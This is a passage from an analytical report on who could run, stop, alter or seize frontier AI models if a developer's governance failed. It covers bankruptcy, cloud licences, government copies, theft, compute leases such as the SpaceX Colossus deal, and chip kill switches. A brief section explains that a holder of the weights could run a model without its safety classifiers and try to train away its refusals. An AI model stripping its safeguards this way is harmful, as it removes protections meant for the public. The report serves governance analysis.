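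The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a provision that allows Anthropic's trust agreement to be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. Its author had worried that investors could use this as a loophole to control the trustees. An independent person then explained that the provision was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trust broke its own rules, but the author had not verified this.

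Under all these arrangements, only officials, investors or the company itself can go to court. Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, but a member of the public who owns no shares has no right to enforce it.

### When the money runs out

Anthropic is far from insolvent. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, nearly twice the $69.8 billion in commitments due within a year. According to Zinner, it expects to net about $117 billion more from its listing and a concurrent private share sale. But its purchase and lease commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future compute and infrastructure leases alone at $417 billion. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would need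 money from new investors to pay most of these bills, and its largest creditors would be the firms that supply the computers.

Some suppliers are also shareholders and potential lenders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of its stock in November, and has offered to lend money for the rent on the equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes whose interest would be added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. The suppliers have little say as shareholders, because Anthropic's strategic partners mainly own Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Rijo also reports that Amazon caps its stake at 12 percent. Insolvency would give the suppliers more influence as creditors, who get paid before shareholders and vote on how to reorganise the company.

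In the United States, a large company would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it deals with its debts. The existing managers usually stay in charge under a judge's supervision, but if they have been dishonest or grossly incompetent, the judge can order that a trustee replace them. Under Chapter 7, the procedure for closing a business, a trustee takes over at once to sell the company's assets and needs the court's permission to keep the business running even briefly. If a developer's board has collapsed, nobody may have clear authority to file, but unpaid creditors can force a company into bankruptcy. They cannot do this to a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation.

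A bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from collecting old debts or seizing property without the court's permission. A compute supplier cannot normally end its contract just because the customer is bankrupt. The developer gets time to decide which contracts to keep, and must catch up on missed payments for those it keeps. It can abandon the others, and the supplier's claim for damages is then added to the developer's unpaid debts. This gives a bankrupt developer surprising power over its compute suppliers, provided it can pay for the computers it uses after the filing.

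That money may be hard to find. A company in bankruptcy cannot hold a lender to an earlier promise of new credit. Anthropic would therefore lose access to any undrawn part of Broadcom's notes and to Google's conditional funding, of which Zinner reports $10 billion remained after the listing. It would need a new lender, who could demand to be repaid first and might insist on a quick sale.

The weights are property that a developer can pledge or sell. A lender can take a security interest in them, meaning a right to be paid from their value, by filing a public notice, much as it would for a customer list. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, which no person wrote, so much of their value depends on keeping them secret. A lender with a claim on the weights may not have a copy, and a copy is worth far less without the engineers and the source code. Rivals also keep releasing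 better models, so the price could fall each week that a dispute continues.

A buyer can get the weights free of the old owner's debts if the judge approves the sale. Approval commonly takes a month or more, though a judge can move faster when the business is losing money quickly. The US government can also block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds. If the bankrupt developer abandons a licence, the licensee can generally go on using the technology as it stood at the time of the filing, as long as it keeps paying. A cloud provider with a hosted copy could therefore keep selling access to it, but could not demand an improved version.

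Safety commitments would be much easier to lose. A developer's published policy on when it will hold back a dangerous model is usually voluntary, and someone who buys only the weights has not adopted it. The buyer must still obey the law, and a judge could approve a sale on condition that the buyer keeps certain promises. But the judge's main task is to get a fair return for creditors, who may prefer a higher bid without conditions. The US Bankruptcy Code provides for an independent ombudsman to advise the court when a sale of personal data would break the company's privacy policy, but it has no such role for model safety.

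A reorganisation could also strip the mission bodies of their power. If a company's debts exceed its value, the court can approve a plan that cancels the existing shares and gives new ones to creditors. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation both depend for their power on shareholder rights, which such a plan could extinguish. The Bankruptcy Code also requires a reorganised company to ban issuing non-voting shares, so Anthropic could no longer give its strategic partners new Class N stock.

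The collapse of Builder.ai in 2025 is a small-scale example of how fast control over cash can decide a company's fate. The British company, whose investors included Microsoft, sold an app-building service that it advertised as AI-driven. It could not keep operating after a lender took about $37 million from its accounts. Press reports put its cloud debts at about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft. Together, the two cloud providers were owed more than the lender had seized, but the lender acted first and could reach the bank account. The case is weak evidence of who would end up with valuable weights, because Builder.ai had no leading model that rivals or governments would have fought over.

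### What a judge can order

A court can settle who has formal authority, often within days if the matter is urgent. It can order an engineer to hand over passwords, forbid anyone to delete the weights, and require a supplier to keep the machines on while it hears the case. It can fine or jail a person who disobeys. These orders work well against people and firms with assets in the country, but they are nearly useless against someone who has already copied the weights to a computer abroad, or against strangers who have downloaded them.

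Custodians and bankruptcy trustees tend to be lawyers or restructuring specialists, so they depend on the staff to tell them whether the model is running safely and what would happen if they switched part of it off. Employees who distrust the new management can leave, because American courts do not order people to perform employment contracts. A bankruptcy judge can approve bonuses for those who stay, with strict limits for executives, but creditors may object because the bonuses would reduce the amount left for them to recover.

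## Who can run or change a model without its developer

A judge who orders a developer's staff to hand over their passwords may not gain access to every copy of its models, because some may be on machines that the staff cannot reach. Amazon and Microsoft both hold copies of leading closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret. The Pentagon uses a version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, that Anthropic says it cannot switch off. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped functioning, some of these copies would keep running, though not every holder could repair or improve its copy.

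### What the weights give their holder

Running a model, which engineers call inference, requires a program that loads the weights onto suitable chips and carries out the model's calculations. A developer writes its inference code for its own designs and machines, so an outsider with only the weights might need weeks of skilled work to run the model quickly and cheaply. After that, the outsider no longer needs the developer, because the model can run without connecting to the developer's servers.

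Holding the weights also lets someone remove the safeguards around a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, runs with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners. Anyone with the underlying model's weights could run it without classifiers. Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The effects of that training are in the weights, though a holder could try to undo them with more training.

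Improving a model takes much more than running it does. Light fine-tuning needs some compute and a set of good examples. Building a clearly better successor needs the training code, the data, far more compute, and people who remember which approaches have already failed, none of which comes with the weights.

A model's weights, the right to use them and the means to improve them can belong to different parties. A thief has the weights but no right to use them. A licensee may have a right to next year's model but depend on the developer to deliver it. Someone who buys the weights from a bankrupt developer also gets the right to use them, but the engineers who could improve them may have left for a competitor.

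| Who has the weights or the machines | Run the model | Stop it | Change it | Admit or exclude users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Its own copies; for others it must ask or sue | Yes | On its own service |
| A cloud provider that operates a hosted copy | Yes | Its own copy | Usually only the filters and instructions around it | Its own customers |
| A cloud provider whose machines the developer operates | Not without the developer's staff | Yes, by shutting down the machines | No | Customers who buy through its accounts |
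| A partner licensed to use the weights and fine-tuning code | Yes | Its own copy | Yes, if it has the staff | Its own customers |
| A government with a copy on an isolated network | Yes | Its own copy | It can refuse updates; retraining needs specialists | Its own officials and contractors |
| A thief | Yes, with enough compute | The stolen copy | Yes, with skilled people | Anyone the thief chooses |

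### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has unusually broad rights to OpenAI's models. According to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which Microsoft (2025) published when OpenAI reorganised, its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They cover the weights, the model architecture (the design that the weights fit into), the inference code and the fine-tuning code. With these, a company can run and adapt a model without help from the developer's engineers.

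The 2025 agreement set separate terms for OpenAI's research, which covered its confidential methods for developing models and any models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to this research were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. After that, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models on sale but lost its rights to any that OpenAI kept to itself, which might be the more capable ones.

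Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and observers thought it might use such a declaration to end or change Microsoft's rights, according to Fortune (2025). A faction that captured OpenAI's board could have tried the same thing. The 2025 agreement removed this option by letting the panel make the final decision on whether OpenAI has reached AGI and by extending Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

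The two companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* that its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, whatever progress its technology makes. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes this to mean that the payments no longer have an "until AGI" condition. A press report reposted in Techyes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) claims that the expert panel and every other term triggered by AGI have been dropped too. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, which is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. The announcement also does not explain what happened to the research rights.

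On the published terms, OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's licence early by declaring AGI. The companies have published only summaries of the contract, and the full text may let either side suspend the arrangement for other reasons. Two days after the April announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, told investors on an earnings call that the company had a frontier model "royalty free" until 2032 and added, "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026). He had an incentive to make the rights sound secure, but he also gave examples of products in which Microsoft was already building on OpenAI's technology.

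Microsoft also trains its own MAI models, so it has staff who could do more of this work. On its next earnings call, Microsoft described a system for its products in which "every model is substitutable" and presented this as a way to keep the business running. If OpenAI's governance failed, Microsoft could probably run, fine-tune and sell access to the released models. It could also gradually replace them with its own.

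Microsoft could not stop every copy of OpenAI's models from running, however. In 2023 OpenAI ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres, but under the 2026 terms it can serve customers through any cloud provider. Microsoft would also need somebody at OpenAI to deliver new models, and its licence would be little help in getting them if nobody was training any. The licence's end date matters less for effective control than for formal authority, because model files on Microsoft's servers will still work in January 2033 unless someone deletes them, though they will be very old by then.

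### Claude on three clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude on different terms, and Amazon is the most independent of Claude's developer. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models from many developers through its Bedrock service. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software, according to AWS's *Data protection*. It stores the copy in accounts that Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates and that developers cannot access.

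Anthropic's engineers cannot log in to Bedrock and switch Claude off, so they would have to ask Amazon to do it. Amazon can run the copy, stop it, limit how much each customer uses and close a customer's account. The training software might also let Amazon fine-tune some developers' models, but AWS does not say which ones. Having the software doesn't give Amazon permission to retrain Claude.

AWS customers can also buy Claude through a second service, which Anthropic operates. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill, while Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages, which may be outside AWS. Customers get their digital keys from AWS, so AWS can shut them out, but Anthropic can refuse their requests or stop the whole service. If Anthropic's staff walked out, this service would probably fail long before Bedrock did,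 even though both appear in the same AWS account.

Microsoft's customers can use Claude either on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Azure, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft could still shut down the Azure machines or close its customers' accounts. By contrast, Microsoft itself operates OpenAI's models on Azure (InfoQ, 2026), so it would be much better prepared to run those models without OpenAI's staff than to run Claude without Anthropic's.

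The address a customer connects to may not show where a model is running. InfoQ reports that customers can reach Claude through an Azure address in Sweden while the model runs elsewhere, possibly in the United States. A Swedish court order to close the local site might therefore not affect the machines producing the answers.

Google's position is less clear. In its guide to the AWS service, Anthropic lists Google Cloud as another host but doesn't say who operates Claude there. Google could keep Claude running much as Amazon could if Google operates it, but would have the same difficulty as Microsoft if Anthropic does.

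In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order. The copies hosted by cloud providers were suspended too, and Anthropic later had to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as on its own services. This shows that a functioning developer can get a model withdrawn everywhere when a government order supports the request, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic could force Amazon to stop running the copy on Bedrock in an ordinary commercial dispute.

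Once another company hosts a copy of a model, the developer controls that copy mostly through contracts. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers make their models available only if Amazon's staff review how customers use them. The developer doesn't see the reviewed material. Amazon normally risks losing future models if it neglects these reviews. If the developer has stopped making models, that risk disappears, and there may be nobody left to complain.

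### Government copies, theft and unauthorised use

Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, Axios reported in April 2026. This claim helped Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk. But the government later stopped arguing that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court still found that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and possible updates.

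On an isolated government network, the government or a contractor owns the machines. Whoever operates them can run the model, stop it and decide which officials use it. The operator also chooses whether to install updates, so the government can keep a version it trusts. It can test a model before deployment, though tests may miss something that training has left in the weights. None of these accounts indicates that the Pentagon has the software or specialists to retrain Claude.

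A thief who copied the weights would not need the developer's cooperation to run or change the model, and the developer could not shut down the copy. A foreign government could probably find the compute to serve thousands of users more easily than a criminal group could. Stealing one model would not automatically give either of them the developer's next one.

Unauthorised use of a service gives an intruder much less control than taking the model's weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, an earlier model than Mythos 5, and limited it to a small group of companies because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Unauthorised users gained access shortly afterwards, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. The article gives few details and does not report that anyone took the weights.

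If the intruders got only access, Anthropic could still run, stop and change Mythos. It temporarily lost control over who used the model, but could regain it by shutting the intruders out. During a governance failure, shutting them out would depend on someone still watching for intruders and believing they had the authority to act. The intruders could still lose access at any moment, whereas a thief with the weights could keep using the model permanently.

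Security Boulevard also reports that in late March Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a tool that uses Claude to write software. Anyone who copied the code could study how the tool worked, but would still have needed Anthropic or a cloud provider to supply the model.

### How quickly a frozen copy loses value

A model that its holder cannot improve will answer questions as well next year as it does today, which may be enough for a bank that uses it to sort letters. But a holder who wants an advantage over others has only a short time to use the model, because newer models keep appearing and some of them are free.

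Anyone may download open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models is a rough measure of how long the advantage lasts. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

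At the May rate, someone with a frozen copy of the best closed model could expect a free model of similar ability to appear after about four months. A particular copy might keep its lead longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was released more than eight months later and scores 151.6. The margin of error on that score is wide enough that Kimi K2.6 could be slightly weaker than GPT-5 or much stronger.

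The lag also depends on the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, so a frozen copy might stay valuable to an intelligence agency for longer than the general index suggests.

Developers also replace closed models quickly. Epoch's release dates show five successors to GPT-5 between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026, so a partner that received GPT-5 in August 2025 and nothing afterwards would have been five releases behind by May 2026. This gives Microsoft or Amazon a strong reason to help a failing developer keep its researchers at work, even if a usable copy of the model is already on their servers.

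A frozen copy also becomes harder to keep safe. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A host without specialists who could do this would have had to add whatever filters it could build, tolerate the weakness or switch the model off.

These estimates assume that other companies keep competing and that some keep publishing their weights. In that case, a frozen closed model could lose much of the advantage the two sides were fighting over during a four-month legal fight over its weights. If the makers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing their weights, the closed model would keep its advantage for longer.

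### Why an open-weight release cannot be taken back

Companies that keep their best models closed sometimes publish the weights of others, and once the weights are public, nobody can shut down every copy. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and its agreement with Microsoft that October allowed it to release more models this way if they met certain capability criteria.

A developer can take down its download page for a model, but people who already have the model can keep it or post it elsewhere. Other companies may also be selling access to it by then. Epoch tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 through Together, hosting companies that did not develop those models. If Moonshot's board resigned, Fireworks would not need Moonshot's help to keep Kimi K2.5 running.

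Some open-weight models come with legal restrictions on their use, and Epoch lists Google's Gemma 4 31B among them. A court can enforce these terms against a company it can identify, but nobody has a complete list of who holds copies, since anyone with the file can pass it on. A copy on a private computer can also run without an internet connection, so the developer cannot send it a command to stop.

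A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can warn users and publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep running it.

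## What compute suppliers can withhold

People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without anyone's permission, but a leading closed model needs many thousands of chips, which its developer usually rents. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The suppliers in such leases can switch the machines off, and some of them compete with Anthropic.

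### Stopping a model without steering it

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute useful to governments, and the same properties help a private supplier in a dispute. Compute is excludable, so a data centre's owner can keep a customer off the chips. It is quantifiable, so a supplier can withhold exactly a third of the chips and bill for the rest. It is detectable, because a large cluster draws so much power that a developer could hardly build a replacement in secret. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms that cannot quickly produce more, so a developer that loses one supplier has few others to turn to.

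A supplier that turns off chips can slow a model, leave some users without it, or stop every copy on its own machines. It cannot change the model's behaviour that way, because the weights stay the same. If a supplier wanted a model to refuse military work, for example, the developer's engineers would have to retrain it or change its instructions. The supplier could threaten to cut off the developer's compute until they did. That would work only if someone at the developer could agree to the change and get it done, and after a governance failure there may be no one who can.

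How much compute suppliers would have to withhold depends on what they want to prevent. A faction that wanted the best existing model only for itself could run it on a small part of the developer's capacity, because serving a few hundred people takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers. Suppliers would have to withdraw nearly all the developer's compute to stop this. They could much more easily stop the faction from training a successor, because training needs a large number of chips in one place.

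### The steps of a withdrawal

To withdraw compute lawfully, a supplier first needs a ground in the contract, usually a missed payment, another serious breach, the end of the term, or a clause that lets either side leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) explains that Anthropic owes much of its compute spending however little its customers use its models, while those customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A governance crisis that frightened customers away could therefore lead Anthropic to miss payments, giving its suppliers a lawful reason to withdraw. A supplier could also withdraw without such a reason and argue about it in court later, though a judge might order it to turn the machines back on within days.

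The supplier then gives notice, which in some contracts lasts 90 days. The developer can use that time to copy its data and half-trained models to other machines and look for new capacity. If the company has two rival boards, both may answer the notice, and the supplier has to decide whose answer counts.

When a supplier withdraws computing capacity, training is likely to suffer first. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of connected chips, so losing some of them halts the run until engineers restart it from a saved version on the remaining chips. The developer can cut back on serving customers more gradually, by shutting down some copies of the model and making users wait longer.

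Somebody must then ration the remaining chips. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of spending on that pool went to serving paying customers, about 7 percent to free access, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. A developer that divided its compute this way could lose half its chips and still serve everyone, if the remaining chips suited the work and it cut research enough. Its leaders might prefer to restrict customers' access to protect work on the next model. If no leader has the authority to choose, the decision falls to the engineers who schedule the machines.

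Customers quickly notice changes in capacity. When Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX in May 2026, it also ended tighter peak-hour limits on its coding tool for some subscribers and raised the limits on business use of its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). A sudden loss of capacity would probably bring such limits back.

Replacing a supplier is the slowest step. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic can buy compute at short notice, but usually at a higher price, and its software must still run on the new supplier's chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building a system that moves work among four families of chips. A developer that had written all its code for one family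 might find spare chips but be unable to use them for weeks. A new supplier would also ask who could sign the contract and who would pay.

### The Colossus lease

SpaceX is the clearest example of a supplier with both the means and a possible motive to withdraw computing capacity. It owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity.

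Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" (Fortune, 2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes the post in which he explained his change of mind. He wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's team and decided they were not evil, and that his own company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

SpaceX also had commercial reasons to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Analysts told Fortune that the lease gave SpaceX a well-known AI customer just before it sold shares to the public. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted by Morningstar, took the lease as a sign that Grok would not stay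 among the leading models, since a company trying to keep up would not give up capacity.

SpaceX published the price of its computing agreements with Anthropic on 20 May, in the filing for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total.

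A week later Musk described a much shorter deal. He called it a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and wrote that "the short term was our request", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but warned that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce.

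The two descriptions are consistent once the initial period is included. Malik (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that SpaceX's amended prospectus of 1 June gave the agreement an initial term of three months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), comparing the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, reported that the final version of 12 June let either party give 90 days' notice after those three months. The lease would therefore run until May 2029 if neither party cancelled, but it could end after about 180 days. By The Next Web's arithmetic, Anthropic had committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the reported total. The final prospectus also described a bigger deal than the one announced, with about 325,000 chips at Colossus and Colossus II.

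Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute". The terms in the prospectus let SpaceX do this only with 90 days' notice, whatever Musk thinks of Claude's behaviour. The full agreements may contain other grounds, but SpaceX argued to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to file them. In practice SpaceX could cut Anthropic off at any time because it runs the building, and the contract would determine what it owed Anthropic for doing so.

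The earliest possible exit under the June terms came in early November 2026, and neither company took it. By then they had enlarged the deal. Anthropic reported in its October filing, quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, that it had agreed to spend "up to $120.5 billion" under agreements running into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX should have delivered all the capacity. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another, so the earliest exits now fall between April and June 2027. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that the arrangement was still in place on 20 November.

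Musk has continued to mock Anthropic in public while SpaceX collects its rent. The lease is evidence that two hostile companies can maintain a profitable contract when both are able to pay and have firm leadership. A supplier would have less reason to expect the next payment from a leaderless tenant.

### What a break would cost each side

SpaceX's loss is easier to estimate. One unnamed customer supplied roughly $5 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of about $14.6 billion. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. That would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest stayed at its third-quarter level.

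If both agreements ended at the end of June 2027, SpaceX would give up at least $55.8 billion in rent by the end of 2028, before counting any rent from new tenants. If finding tenants at the same rent took three months, it would lose only $9.3 billion. SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. But few companies could take over hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, because it would have had to file the contract if its business were "substantially dependent" on it.

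SpaceX's AI division still needs the revenue from its cloud agreements. In the second quarter, they brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in revenue, and it still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the first quarter, before the lease, the division lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

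Anthropic's loss would depend on how it rationed its remaining compute. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, $3.1 billion of compute a month corresponds to about $6.4 billion of revenue. That exceeds Anthropic's total monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was about $5.6 billion, based on the quarterly figure of $16.8 billion in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The calculation overstates the loss because most of the compute doesn't directly produce revenue.

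A better estimate starts from SpaceX's share of the capacity. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount at an average of about $103 billion a year after delivery. SpaceX's part would be about $37 billion, or 36 percent. Suppose Anthropic divided its compute as it did in the first half of 2026, when serving users took at most 34 percent, and then lost 36 percent of the total. It could keep serving every user, but research would fall from 66 percent of the old total to 30 percent, a cut of more than half.

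That figure is rough because a dollar does not buy the same amount of computing everywhere. The share could also be larger in spring 2027, when SpaceX will have delivered its chips and other suppliers will still be building. Anthropic seems to have paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter, nearly as much as the $5.6 billion it spent on all its compute in the second quarter.

SpaceX would lose rent that a new tenant could replace. Anthropic could protect most of its revenue for a while, but it would fall behind on its next model. Epoch AI estimates that free models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a half-year delay could erase most of Anthropic's lead.

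### Anthropic's other contracts

Anthropic has spread its orders across many suppliers. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's list of the contracts in Anthropic's October filing. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
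| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
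| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part, if Lambda fails to secure its building in time |
| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion expected | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach |

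On the published terms, SpaceX has the most freedom to leave, because it can give notice even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong. Either side can also end most of the Lambda deal, but only if Lambda doesn't secure its building. The column shows when Anthropic may leave, and a supplier's rights may be different. Long contracts of this kind usually let a supplier suspend service to a customer that stops paying, so they would protect Anthropic much better if a supplier changed its mind than if Anthropic ran short of cash.

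More than half of the listed spending goes to TPUs, and a little under a third to Nvidia chips. These shares are approximate because the amounts mix minimums, ceilings and estimates. Judging by these shares, Google could do more damage to Anthropic in the long run than Nvidia or SpaceX could, even where the contract is with Broadcom. Google also invests in Anthropic, uses its models and sells a competing one. Anthropic warns in its filing, quoted by Forlini, that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from the capacity it orders.

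Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself, while partners find the sites and power and run the data centres. This makes Anthropic less dependent on rival cloud providers, but it also means that several suppliers, instead of one, may each be able to stop the same data centre.

### Nvidia's influence over its customers' customers

A chipmaker has less direct control over a model than a data centre's owner does. It can refuse to sell chips, deliver them late, or send its newest ones to other customers, but it can't stop a model from running on chips it has already sold. These measures put the developer at a disadvantage a year or more later, when its rivals have newer machines.

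Nvidia could have more immediate influence through the cloud firms that buy its chips. In August 2026 the press reported that Nvidia had restricted which customers those firms could lease its chips to, which Nvidia denied. If the report was right, Nvidia could shut a developer out of data centres that Nvidia does not own. It would hardly need a formal veto, because a cloud firm that expects a shortage has good reason to please the company that will decide how many chips it gets next year. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the report was right, since a cloud firm might turn a customer away without any written instruction.

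Nvidia also finances the firms that rent out its chips. In September 2025 it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Press reports that month described a deal of about $1.5 billion in which Nvidia would rent its own chips back from Lambda, now one of Anthropic's suppliers. Guarantees like these help a young cloud firm to borrow. If CoreWeave's customers stopped renting, Nvidia would be paying for the unused capacity and could probably choose who used it next.

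The same arrangements tie Nvidia to its customers' success. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. At the same time, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic collapsed, it would hurt Nvidia as both a shareholder and a chip seller.

### Location checks and remote shut-off

A chipmaker would have far more power if it could control chips after selling them. Sastry and colleagues list possible tools for enforcing AI rules, including physical limits on how many chips can work together and remote enforcement through hardware. They disagree about which tools are desirable and warn that such controls could concentrate power.

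A location check is the milder measure. A server at a known location sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a response signed with a secret key stored only on the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check can reveal that somebody has smuggled a chip to another continent. It cannot show who is using the chip or which model runs on it, so it would be little help in a fight between two factions at the same company.

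A chip could be designed to work only with a digital licence that expires every few weeks. Whoever held the signing key could then shut the chip off remotely by refusing to renew the licence, no matter where the chip was or who owned it. In a governance failure, the key-holder could halt a captured developer without help from the data centre's owner, and could also stop a thief from running stolen weights on such chips. But the key-holder would become a very valuable target, because anyone who captured it or stole the key could threaten every developer that used the chips.

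In May 2025 the Chip Security Act, a US Senate bill, proposed location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. That August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building any hidden access or "kill switch" into chips. He thought hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use it, and that foreign customers would lose trust in American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, since foreign customers might buy elsewhere. But the security argument doesn't depend on that interest, because an intruder could also use a switch built to stop a rogue developer.

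Nvidia objects much less to checks that the customer controls. In December 2025 it described optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips, including their location, and said the software could not switch a chip off. An owner who wanted to hide a chip could choose not to install the software. Any compulsory control would also apply mainly to new chips, so developers would still have the older ones they already use.

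### Why a supplier may hold back

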